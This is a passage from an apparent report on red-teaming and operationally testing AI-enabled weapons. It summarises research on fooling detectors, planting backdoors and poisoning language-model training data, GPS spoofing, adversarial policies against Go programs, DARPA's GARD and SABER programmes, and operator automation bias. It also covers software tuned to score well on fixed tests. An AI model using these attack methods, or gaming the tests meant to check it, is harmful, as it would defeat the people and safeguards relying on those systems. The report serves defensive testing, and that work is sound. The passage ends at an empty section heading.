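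Thermal cameras, which a munition might use at night, have similar weaknesses. In *Fooling Thermal Infrared Pedestrian Detectors in Real World Using Small Bulbs*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2021) tested a board carrying a pattern of small heat sources, with a blank board as a control. In digital tests, the patterned board reduced the detector's average precision, a combined measure of misses and false alarms, by 64%, and the blank board reduced it by 30%. In real videos, the reductions were 34% and 15%. Nearly half of the patterned board's apparent effect therefore came from covering part of the person. The attack still worked in real videos, but its advantage over the blank board fell from about 34 percentage points to about 20.

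None of these experiments involved a military recogniser or a camera diving from hundreds of metres up. They give a red team good reason to try this kind of attack on the munition, but their percentages can't be used to reliably estimate how often it would succeed.

### Corrupting the training data

An opponent who can influence the training data can teach the model a hidden response to a signal of their choosing, known as a backdoor, and so may not need to deceive the finished system by trial and error. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg demonstrated this in *BadNets* (2017) with a traffic-sign recogniser that performed normally on clean images but misread more than 90% of stop signs that carried the signal. They also put a yellow sticky note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This single photograph shows that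 the attack can work on a physical object, but not how often it would succeed.

Ordinary accuracy tests are nearly useless for finding a backdoor, because the model behaves well whenever the signal is absent. Researchers have since built scanners that look for backdoors, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, given standard assumptions in cryptography, a malicious trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find. A clean scan is therefore weaker evidence than records showing where the data came from and who handled them.

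Even a small share of bad data may compromise a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger models had seen far more clean text. The experiment was entirely digital, and image recognisers may behave differently. But an army should not assume that buying a larger dataset makes a few poisoned samples harmless.

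### Attacking navigation, links and software

Navigation attacks have worked outdoors for more than a decade. In a 2012 field test at White Sands in New Mexico, University of Texas researchers sent false GPS signals to a small uncrewed helicopter. Kerns, Shepard and colleagues (2014) report in *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control via GPS Spoofing* that they took control of the helicopter's estimate of its own position and caused navigation errors from which it could not recover. In 2013, members of the group steered a 65-metre yacht hundreds of metres off its intended track, and no alarm sounded on the bridge.

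Both vehicles relied on civilian signals. Military receivers can use encrypted signals that are much harder to imitate, and a munition can compare its satellite position with its camera or motion sensors. Those defences need testing together, since an enemy might jam the encrypted signal first and see what the munition falls back on.

Britain, Australia and the United States tried attacks of this kind on robotic ground vehicles in late 2023. Australian scientists simulated attacks on the vehicles' radio links, optical sensors and navigation at a training area in South Australia (Cooper 2024, *DOD, International Partners Test Robotic Vehicles & Sensors in Joint Trial*). A Pentagon official called the red-teaming "rigorous", but the governments did not announce how many attacks worked.

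The most instructive software experiment comes from DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme, which rewrote critical software for several vehicles, including Boeing's uncrewed Little Bird helicopter, and used mathematical proof to rule out whole classes of error. At the start of the programme, hackers could take over such vehicles fairly easily. In 2015 DARPA gave a red team six weeks with the improved helicopter and access to part of its onboard computer. The team could not break out of that part or disrupt the flight.

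That null result is meaningful evidence because the attackers had generous access, a known amount of time and earlier successes against unimproved vehicles. It applies to the software the engineers had verified, but not to a learned recogniser, because nobody can write a complete specification of what a tank looks like.

Software red-teaming is also becoming faster. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which finished in August 2025, automated systems searched 54 million lines of real code to which the organisers had added flaws. Federal News Network's *DARPA eyes transition of AI Cyber Challenge tech to ‘widespread use’* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the added flaws and repaired 43 of those. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the code. An army could run such tools after every software update, but they look for programming errors, and a munition can attack an ambulance even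 if its software has none.

### Learning the machine's habits

An opponent can also exploit the way a system makes decisions, without attacking its sensors or software. The clearest experiment comes from Go, a board game in which programs have beaten the best human players since 2016. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Training it took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

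The attacking program played Go so poorly that ordinary amateurs could beat it. It beat KataGo by steering the game into a rare kind of position, with a large ring of stones, in which KataGo failed to detect the danger until it was too late. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help. This is roughly the board-game equivalent of a physical trial, because it showed that a person could exploit a weakness found by a specialised program.

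KataGo's developers then added positions of this kind to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested that defence and two others. The second repeatedly trained the program against new attackers, and the third used a different type of neural network. The defences often stopped the old attacks, but newly trained attackers still won 91%, 81% and 78% of games against the three defended programs. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring.

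These results make it less likely that adding the red team's examples to the training data will repair a weapon. Go's rules never change and both players see the whole board, so a Go program should be easier to defend than a weapon on a battlefield. However, attackers can easily play millions of games of Go, an advantage they may lack in war. An enemy can't launch the army's munitions a million times, but one who has captured a few could copy the software and practise against it in a simulator.

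Even without a copy, enemy soldiers may notice patterns in the munition's behavior. If it always attacks the leading vehicle in a column, the enemy will put something worthless at the front. A red team should therefore watch many sorties and try to predict the munition's next decision each time. If the team can predict most decisions, testers should find out what an enemy would gain by predicting them too.

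### GARD, SABER and crowdsourced exercises

DARPA has run two programmes on attacks against AI. The first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), ran from about 2020 to 2024 and mainly produced research and shared tools. Researchers used its Armory software to run the same attack against different defences under the same conditions. This matters because people who invent a defence tend to test it against weak attacks. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, contributed more than 1,000 photographs of printed attack patterns in real places. Researchers can use these to test defences against physical attacks without printing their own patterns, but the photographs can't show how a new defence would perform against patterns an opponent designed to defeat it.

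The second programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), moves the work into the field. DARPA says earlier researchers usually tested attacks with "relatively pristine control" compared with a battlefield, so the risk to deployed systems remains largely unknown. Bastian, an Army officer who manages the programme, told potential contractors that operational red-teaming of AI did not exist, though the Australian trial suggests this was a slight overstatement. He also said the Pentagon lacked suitable tools, tactics and test grounds, and had no proper guidelines for certifying AI red teams.

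SABER's red team combines physical deception, attacks on AI models, hacking and electronic warfare. The plan has two nine-month exercises. In the first, the team tries to slow down an autonomous ground vehicle as it crosses rough terrain. In the second, it tries to make a drone fail on reconnaissance or strike missions. Each exercise has experiments at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9, and the team's effectiveness is

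R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, so a lower P means more damage. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, scaled so that analysts can add them, and the weights θ sum to one. The programme aims to raise R 40% above its starting value by the fourth experiment.

Suppose an attack slows the vehicle from 20 to 12 kilometres per hour, so P is 0.6. With T at 0.5, C at 0.4 and weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, R is about 1.9. If the team later cuts both T and C to 0.15, R rises by 40% although the attack slows the vehicle no further. Easier attacks are a threat, so it is reasonable to reward finding them, but officials will need to see P, T and C separately.

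Average speed also doesn't capture the most dangerous failures. An attack that made the vehicle ignore pedestrians might not slow it. For the example munition, the equivalent of P would have to include wrongful strikes and ignored abort orders as well as missed tanks.

The design has two other weaknesses as a test of red-teaming. SABER's stated hypothesis is that a team with its tools will do better than a team without them, but Bastian's plan compares the team with its own first experiment, so any improvement will come partly from nine months of practice on the same vehicle. The programme also excludes conventional hacking and jamming unless they affect the AI. This keeps the research focused, but an enemy would not limit its attacks in this way.

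A reusable toolkit is one of SABER's main products, according to DARPA (2025). The agency heavily emphasizes new and varied attacks, and also considers repeatability important. Commanders deciding whether to field a weapon would probably put repeatability first, since an attack that works once in 50 attempts may be scientifically interesting but of little use to an enemy.

Contracts followed in 2026. *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) reports a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems in February. In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to write software and take part in field tests. No results from either contract appeared to be public by late 2026.

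The Pentagon has also tried larger groups of testers. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office worked with the non-profit Humane Intelligence on an exercise in which more than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three language models on summarising medical notes and answering medical questions. In January 2025 the office announced more than 800 findings of possible weaknesses or bias.

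Crowds bring variety, since working clinicians will think of questions that a security specialist would not. But a count of 800 findings is hard to interpret unless someone removes duplicates, checks each finding and records how many attempts the crowd made. The method would also be harder to apply to the munition. Thousands of people could try to fool its recogniser with photographs, but few could fly the munition, and publishing the recogniser would help the enemy.

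### Cyber red teams in operational tests

Red-teaming is much better established for computer networks than for AI. The operational test office (DOT&E) reports that it supported more than 70 cyber assessments in fiscal 2025, including exercises in which teams imitated foreign hackers. Nine assessments tested physical security, because someone who gets into a building can often get into its network. In six longer campaigns, teams kept up their attacks as a foreign intelligence service would.

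Of the 12 systems whose survivability the office judged that year, six passed, four failed and two passed in part. Cyber weaknesses were the main reason for the poor results. The 50% pass rate was higher than the 30% of the previous nine years, but with only 12 systems, a result at least that good would occur by chance about one time in eight if the underlying rate were still 30%.

The office also reported that its red teams found it harder to get into networks and stay there. This could mean that defences have improved or that the teams have fallen behind. The office says the teams need more resources, so it is hard to attribute the whole change to better defences. Planting weaknesses for the teams to find would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

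Work on AI is at an earlier stage. In October 2024 the office's cyber programme took part in a Navy event that pitted AI attack tools against AI defence tools, and it later held three working groups on assessment methods. The published account describes preparations and partnerships, not attack success rates.

### Late, friendly or ignored

Critics of red-teaming complain that it often happens after the design is fixed, when repairs are expensive. A team that attacks an early prototype may spend months on software that engineers are about to replace, but early testing can also help developers fix problems sooner. It did so for the Joint Fires Network, which connects sensors and weapons across the services and for which DOT&E provided six cyber assessments in fiscal 2025. For the munition, a small team could examine the training data and recogniser before the airframe exists, and a red team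 could attack the complete weapon in a second campaign before the fielding decision.

Evidence also supports the complaint that red teams are too friendly. In 2025, commanders were still wary of cyber attacks that might spoil their exercises and mostly allowed controlled, low-impact ones. The test office lists networks off-limits to testers among the limitations of its tests. The most famous case is Millennium Challenge, a huge American war game in 2002. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general who commanded the enemy side, sank more than a dozen simulated warships in a surprise attack. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do, and he gave up his role in protest.

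The organisers were justified in restarting the game, because thousands of troops had gathered to practise other things and ending the exercise in its first days would have wasted their time. But that did not justify discarding the result or preventing the team playing the enemy from trying something similar. It is better to separate training from the search for failures. Red teams can attack freely on a copy of the network or a spare set of munitions, and the exercise can then include the effects of any attack that worked.

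Even an unrestricted red team can only imitate the enemies it imagines. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems acknowledges that assumptions about the adversary may not match real threats. Intelligence about enemy tactics and changes in the team's membership both help, but neither removes the problem.

The most serious complaint is that programmes ignore what red teams find. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (GAO, 2018) describes one Pentagon assessment in which only 1 of 20 previously identified weaknesses had been corrected. Some programme officials dismissed test results as unrealistic. They may sometimes have been right, because a team working inside the building with the source code can do things that an enemy cannot. Programmes and red teams therefore need to agree on the threat model and the severity rules before the campaign, when nobody knows which weapons will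 perform badly.

One remedy is "purple teaming", in which attackers and defenders work together. DOT&E reports that in several such events, attackers exposed a weakness and the system's owners repaired it almost immediately. Working together sacrifices some independence, and people who helped design a repair are poor judges of whether it works, so a separate team should carry out the final attack. If a weakness remains after that, the official who approves the munition should sign a statement naming the attack, the conditions in which it works and the reason for accepting the risk.

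## Testing the operator and the machine together

An operator who watches the machine and can abort its attack counts as a safeguard only if tests show that the operator notices its errors in time to stop them. Programmes often point to this operator when responding to a red team's findings.

A machine that passes tests on its own may still fail with its crew. Suppose the example munition alerts its operator whenever it is unsure about a vehicle, and continues its attack unless the operator objects within ten seconds. Testers who examine the munition by itself might score every alert as a safe outcome. In service, the operator may be watching another munition when the alert arrives, or may have stopped looking closely after approving the last fifty alerts.

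### Automation bias and calibrated trust

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when an operator lets the munition dive at a bus because the screen labels it a troop carrier. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning.

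People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Calibrated trust means that an operator's reliance on a system matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. An operator with calibrated trust might let an autonomous munition operate over open desert without intervening, but check every attack near farmland. Training that raises or lowers trust equally in all situations would not produce this.

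### What to measure

Testers need to measure reliance separately for cases where the machine is right and cases where it is wrong. Suppose two operators each review 100 proposed attacks, of which 90 are correct:

| | Correct attacks allowed (of 90) | Wrong attacks allowed (of 10) | Total allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| Operator B | 88 | 2 | 90 |

Operators A and B both allow 90% of the attacks, so they would look equally good in a report that gave only the acceptance rate. But operator A allows correct and wrong attacks at the same rate, so A's review only adds delay. Operator B stops eight of the ten wrong attacks and only two correct ones.

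Testers should measure time to intervene from when an error becomes visible on the operator's screen to when the abort order reaches the munition. If a dive lasts 12 seconds, the munition can't pull out in the last three, and the video and radio links add two seconds of delay, the operator has seven seconds to react. Even if the average reaction time is five seconds, one operator in five may take longer than seven. A fifth of the aborts would then arrive too late, and testers should count those as failed interventions.

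Workload affects how well operators supervise the machine. Testers can ask operators to rate their mental effort, time pressure and frustration after each session, and can give them a second task, such as answering radio calls, to see when their performance drops. They can also increase the number of munitions each operator supervises from one to two to four and record how many errors the operator catches at each step. Very low workload is also a problem, because people who have had nothing to do for three hours tend to stop paying attention.

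Testers can find out whether operators understand the system's limits by showing them a series of situations and asking how likely the munition is to choose correctly in each. If operators expect 90% accuracy in both desert and farmland, but trials showed 95% in desert and 70% in farmland, they will check the munition's choices too little over farmland.

None of these measures is unusual, but the Department of Defense acknowledges in its guidebook on autonomous systems that its models and measures for teams of people and autonomous machines are "not yet comprehensive or mature".

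### Why tests with many planted errors mislead

Suppose the munition chooses the wrong vehicle in 2% of its attacks. Testers want to know how often the operator will catch these errors, and waiting for them to occur naturally would take a long time. They therefore prepare 200 recorded attacks, make 100 of them wrong, and find that operators stop 90 of the 100. In service, where an operator sees 49 correct attacks for every wrong one, the same people catch only 60% of errors. Over 10,000 attacks, the difference looks like this:

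| Catch rate | Wrong attacks by the machine | Stopped by the operator | Remaining | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, from the test | 200 | 180 | 20 | 0.2% |
| 60%, in service | 200 | 120 | 80 | 0.8% |

The test would have understated the number of wrongful strikes by a factor of four, although the testers counted everything correctly.

The 90% and 60% are invented, but the direction of the effect is well established. Psychologists who study visual search call it the prevalence effect. In experiments modelled on airport baggage screening, people miss a larger share of the weapons when few bags contain one, partly because they give up searching sooner. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Improving a machine can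 therefore make its supervisor worse at catching its errors.

If operators in the example also abort 5% of the correct attacks, they will stop 490 correct attacks for every 120 wrong ones, so about four in five aborts will be mistakes. A commander who keeps hearing about wasted munitions may well discourage aborts, which would lower the catch rate further.

Testers could fix this by testing at the error rate expected in service, but that takes a lot of time. To estimate a catch rate of about 60% to within 10 percentage points, they need to observe roughly 92 errors. If half the attacks are wrong, that takes about 184 attacks. If 2% are wrong, it takes 4,600, or 77 hours at one attack a minute. Twenty operators could share this in sessions of just under four hours, but each would see only four or five errors, and differences between operators would widen the margin of error. Improving the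 munition makes it even harder to show that the operator contributes anything, because at one error in 1,000 attacks, testers would need 92,000 attacks.

A cheaper compromise is to measure the catch rate at several error rates, such as 50%, 10% and 2%, and see how quickly it falls as errors become rarer. Testers can also insert occasional errors into routine training over several months without telling the operators when to expect them. They should never do this with a live weapon.

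The planted errors must also resemble the machine's real ones. Anyone would notice a planted attack on a bright yellow bus, but the munition's real mistakes are likely to involve dusty, half-hidden vehicles that confuse people too. Testers should take the errors from earlier trials of the munition and show the operator the same poor video, with the label that the software put on the screen.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

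During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The Patriot could detect an object, classify it and recommend or carry out an attack largely automatically. Public summaries of the official inquiries show how a system that worked well against its intended targets could fail with trained people in charge.

Patriot units were in Iraq and Kuwait to stop ballistic missiles. They had no general air defence role, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The Defense Science Board (2005) wrote in a summary of its classified report on the system's performance that Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. It judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably successful.

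The first aircraft was a British Tornado, returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. According to the RAF board of inquiry's account in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Tornado was beginning its descent when the Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The system sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired.

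The board of inquiry identified several causes:

- The army had programmed the Patriot with broad criteria that covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The Tornado's flight path met them. The board thought the criteria should have reflected the missiles Iraq was known to have.
- Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training concentrated on generic threats and did not focus on recognising false alarms. If this crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.
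- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with another battery, and could not see the wider air picture.
- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure, that the cockpit did not display. The battery had also not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.

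The crew broke no rules. US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). In its announcement, Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF. The British board's longer list is more useful to a tester because it includes faults that would remain even if every aircraft's IFF worked.

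The second aircraft, shot down near Karbala on 2 April, was a US Navy F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Central Command's summary of that inquiry, described in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which recorded it as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that it was itself the target. Each report made the soldiers at the other sites more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that soldiers also violated the procedures for preparing to launch. Central Command did not give details of the violations or explain why the operators mistook a plane for a missile, which flies faster.

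This case shows why testers shouldn't count people as independent safeguards. If three operators each catch 60% of errors independently, all three will miss only 6.4%. If the second and third mostly trust the first, the combined miss rate stays close to 40%. Testers can measure how much the operators rely on each other by giving one team member false tracks and recording how often the others accept them.

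### What the Patriot's preparation had left out

The Defense Science Board found that the Patriot's largely automatic operation, and its operators' training to trust the software, suited a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, they instead faced nine ballistic missiles among some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. The board put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at about 4,000 to one.

Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,500, so a trial with 300 friendly flights would have had only about a 1.5% chance of producing one. But the error rate was high among the objects the crews fired at. Of the 11 targets in the inquiries' accounts, nine were missiles and two, nearly one in five, were friendly aircraft.

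The public summaries show that Patriot crews had too little practice with false alarms and that their way of operating was poorly suited to skies full of friendly aircraft. The summaries do not describe the system's prewar tests in enough detail to establish exactly which situations those tests omitted. Pentagon testers later noted that evaluating a Patriot battalion requires simulators that can present realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft.

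The encrypted IFF mode had performed poorly in many training exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had been determined enough to fix it. More testing would not have helped with this well-known weakness, because the army and its partners already had the evidence and did not act on it.

The board sensibly recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support it, but more control does not guarantee better decisions. Testers could check whether decisions improve by replaying the Tornado's approach, with its IFF silent, during a long shift of ordinary traffic and counting how many crews hold their fire. They should also replay attacks by real anti-radiation missiles, because a crew that always waits will eventually lose its radar and may be killed.

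Crews still make similar mistakes with newer equipment. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea, destroying one and narrowly missing the other, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets* (2025). Nobody died. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that Navy investigators found key systems, including the data network linking ships and aircraft, had been failing for weeks beforehand. Testing a crew only with working displays and data links would not cover that situation.

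### Experiments on who follows the machine

Accident reports show what went wrong in particular cases but not how common over-reliance is. Experiments can measure this, though under much easier conditions. The largest experiment with a military task, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), involved 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia.

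Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds. In most rounds they gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether the advice was correct. In a control condition, they received no advice.

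Participants changed their answer after 23% of the recommendations. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. Participants who got every practice aircraft right changed their answer on AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

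These rates measure willingness to change an answer, which differs from automation bias because people should change a wrong answer when given good advice. Horowitz and Kahn offer some evidence on the quality of the changes. Among participants who had done poorly in practice, accuracy in using advice rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased.

Surprisingly, telling participants that the AI adviser had undergone extensive testing raised the rate at which they changed their answers by only about 1.7 percentage points. An army that gives its operators a good test report should not assume that they will rely on the system accordingly.

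Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier study who had attended university and were 25 or younger. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the AI's advice, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the comparison group, in 3.9% of trials versus 9.0%. Those percentages appear to include trials in which the advice was right. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

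Cadets also paid more attention than the public to how extensively the adviser had been tested. They changed their answer 8.5% of the time when it had been extensively tested and 4.6% when it had not, while the public barely distinguished between the two. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is a good habit in general, but it did not help in the experiment because the researchers assigned correct and incorrect advice at random under both descriptions.

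The result on algorithm aversion is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. But the percentages are based on 516 trials, which is nearly all of the 524 or so easier trials in which cadets should have received AI advice under the design. They therefore seem to include trials where the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer, and a cadet who keeps a correct answer after the AI confirms it has not rejected the advice.

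The study's results for military users are encouraging, but they don't show that military training caused the difference. Cadets were better at the task, scoring 77% in practice rounds against 52% for the public, and they took part three years later, when AI tools were far more familiar. They were also students answering a 12-minute survey, with no one's life at stake. The design could not measure errors of omission.

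Neither experiment reproduces the conditions that most worry testers. About half of the advice was wrong, so participants never watched a machine succeed for days before it failed. Operators' catch rate for the example munition has to be measured using the munition itself, its real display and people who have grown used to it.

### Can a test measure human judgment?

Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but sets no measure of what is appropriate. For the example munition, a commander exercises much of that judgment before launch by choosing the search area, the time limit and the kind of target, so testing only the operator's abort button would miss those choices.

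Testers could examine whether commanders base their decisions on the right facts. They might give commanders two briefings, identical except that one mentions a market in a village inside the search area. If 80% of commanders launch in both cases, the market is not influencing their decisions. Testers could then change something irrelevant, such as whether the software displays its confidence as "high" or "87%". If that changes more decisions than the market did, the display is unduly influencing the commanders. Testers can also leave out an important fact, such as the age of the last reconnaissance photograph, and see who asks for it.

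Some critics doubt that any such measure captures judgment. A commander can reason well and still hit the wrong vehicle, or reason badly and be lucky, so the outcome of a single decision is a poor guide to how well the commander reasoned. Experienced commanders may also disagree about whether a risk to civilians is acceptable. People value judgment most in situations nobody foresaw, and testers can't write scoring rules for those. Operators may also game any fixed measure. If the rules require them to study each target for at least 20 seconds, some will let the time pass without studying it and then press the button.

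A related worry is that a person can have the formal authority to decide but too little time or information to use it. *Meaning-less Human Control* captures this worry in its title. The study examines air defence systems, including the Patriot cases and the shootdowns of three airliners.

A low score can show that an operator did not exercise good judgment, although critics are right that a high score would not prove that the operator did. An operator who sees the target for two seconds, has no other source of information and approves every attack is not exercising judgment in any useful sense, regardless of the procedure. Testers can therefore set minimum conditions for time, information, understanding and the ability to stop an attack, and reject a system that does not meet them.

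A force could ask commanders in a trial to record their reasons before each launch, and have experienced officers and lawyers review those reasons. The reviewers should work separately, so that testers can see how much they agree. They should finish before they learn what the munition hit, because people tend to judge the same decision more harshly when it ended badly.

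## Keeping the evidence valid after updates and in service

A trial result describes one version of a system, with one kind of crew, in the conditions of the trial. Once the example munition is in service, its software, surroundings and enemies will change, sometimes within weeks. Schmidt and Guertin (2026) report in *The Pentagon’s Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* that the US Navy updated its Aegis combat software at sea in 2024. Both have headed the operational test office, and they warn that the Pentagon can now field software faster than anyone can objectively assess it. After each change, testers have to work out which old results still apply.

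### What a change does to earlier results

| Change to the munition or its surroundings | Results that may still hold | Results that need new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Software update to the route planner | Recognition from familiar angles | Boundary keeping, abort times, recognition from any new angles of approach |
| New thermal camera | Range of the radio link | All recognition results, and flying time if the camera is heavier or uses more power |
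| Move to a new region | Time taken to obey an abort order | Detection and wrongful-strike rates, navigation by camera |
| New enemy tactic | Results against vehicles that do not use it | Overall failure rates, and any result the tactic could affect |

The army can schedule new tests when it installs a camera or moves a unit, but it may not learn of a new enemy tactic until the munition has begun to fail.

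Testers can sometimes measure the effect of an update without flying. They feed recordings from earlier flights to both versions of the software and compare their decisions to attack or hold off. Any wrongful strike by the new version is either one the old version would also have made or a case where the two disagree, so

new wrongful-strike rate ≤ old wrongful-strike rate + rate of disagreement

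Suppose trials have shown that the old version's wrongful-strike rate is below 1 in 1,000, and the two versions agree on all of 10,000 independent recordings that match the conditions of use. The disagreement rate is then below about 0.3 in 1,000, so the new version's wrongful-strike rate is below about 1.3 in 1,000. Each limit has 95% confidence, so the sum has at least 90%. Analysts need to establish what a vehicle in the recordings really was only when the versions disagree, so if that happens 60 times, they need to examine only those 60 cases.

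However, the recordings show only what the camera saw on the old version's route. If the new version would have turned left where the old one turned right, the recordings contain no images of what it would have met. Replay therefore works well for testing a new recogniser but badly for testing a new route planner.

### Regression testing

Regression testing means rerunning earlier tests after a change to check that whatever used to work still does. For the munition, it could have five steps:

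1. Engineers freeze the new version and list their changes. Testers keep a working copy of the old version.
2. Testers run both versions through a fixed set of scenarios. The set covers every task the munition has permission to perform, and includes every failure that testers, red teams or users have found.
3. Testers run both versions through new scenarios that the engineers have not seen. Some represent recent operations and others concentrate on the change, such as flights along the boundary after an update to the route planner.
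4. Testers compare the versions using a rule they wrote before seeing any results.
5. If the new version passes, testers fly a few live sorties to check that the real munition behaves as it did in the replays and simulations.

Testers should compare the old and new versions scenario by scenario. Suppose the fixed set has 2,000 scenarios with one tank or other target in each. The old version detects 1,800 targets and the new one detects 1,820, finding 70 that the old version missed and missing 50 that it found. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in twelve, so the evidence of improvement is weak. The 50 lost targets deserve more attention. If 40 of them are self-propelled guns, the update has made the munition worse at detecting that type of target while raising its overall detection rate.

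Testers might reject any update that makes a new wrongful strike, and flag any that does significantly worse in some group of conditions. With 20 independent groups and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, an update that is no worse than the old version still has a 64% chance of raising at least one flag. Testers should therefore respond to a flag by running more scenarios from that group, and reject the update if the drop persists.

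The fixed set becomes less useful the more engineers work with it. Suppose they build 50 candidate versions, all with a true detection rate of 90%, and submit the one that scores best on 500 fixed scenarios. If the candidates' errors are independent, the winner will score about 93% on average, by luck alone. Software trained on the fixed scenarios can also get a perfect score without having improved.

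Testers can guard against systems being tuned to the test by keeping some scenarios secret, as a red team can with some of its attack patterns. A much higher detection rate on the fixed set than on the secret one is a sign of tuning. Replacing the secret scenarios regularly also helps, because engineers learn a little about them from each pass or fail. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems recommends updating test data regularly because operating conditions and threats change.

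### Modular design and retraining

Rerunning every test after every update would be slow, so engineers try to limit how much of the system a change can affect. In a modular design, they divide the system into parts that exchange information only through defined connections. Code isolation goes further by separating critical software from the rest, so that a failure in one part can't corrupt another. The guidebook recommends thorough tests for changes to critical software and shorter ones for other changes.

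Engineers could isolate the programs that arm the munition's warhead, carry out abort orders and enforce the boundary. An update to the maintenance menu would then need only a brief test, provided testers had first shown that the isolation works, including under heavy load. If the new menu uses so much of a shared processor that abort orders take an extra second, the abort program is not isolated from the menu.

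The guidebook warns that modular designs can also hide dependencies. Suppose the munition attacks when its recogniser reports at least 80% confidence, and the old recogniser was right in 80% of the cases just above that threshold. A retrained recogniser might report the same 80% when it is right only 60% of the time. The error rate in those cases would then have doubled, even though the attack rule and the connection between the two parts had not changed.

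Retraining a neural network largely defeats attempts to limit retesting. In ordinary software, an engineer can often identify the changed lines and find the functions that use them. Retraining can adjust millions of numbers that all contribute to recognising every kind of vehicle. A network retrained to recognise tanks under camouflage nets may start misidentifying tractors, even if no tractor pictures were added to or removed from the training data. Adjusting only a few of the numbers doesn't solve this, because those few can still affect the response to every image.

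The guidebook describes an extreme case, "catastrophic forgetting", in systems that keep learning in service. If an important situation rarely comes up, later learning may overwrite what the system had learned about it. Engineers who retrain the munition mostly on recent desert images could likewise make it lose its ability to recognize ambulances. The test results for the abort and boundary programs still hold because those programs are isolated, but testers have to repeat the recognition tests across the whole operating envelope and then test the complete munition.

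### The 30-day rule for new AI models

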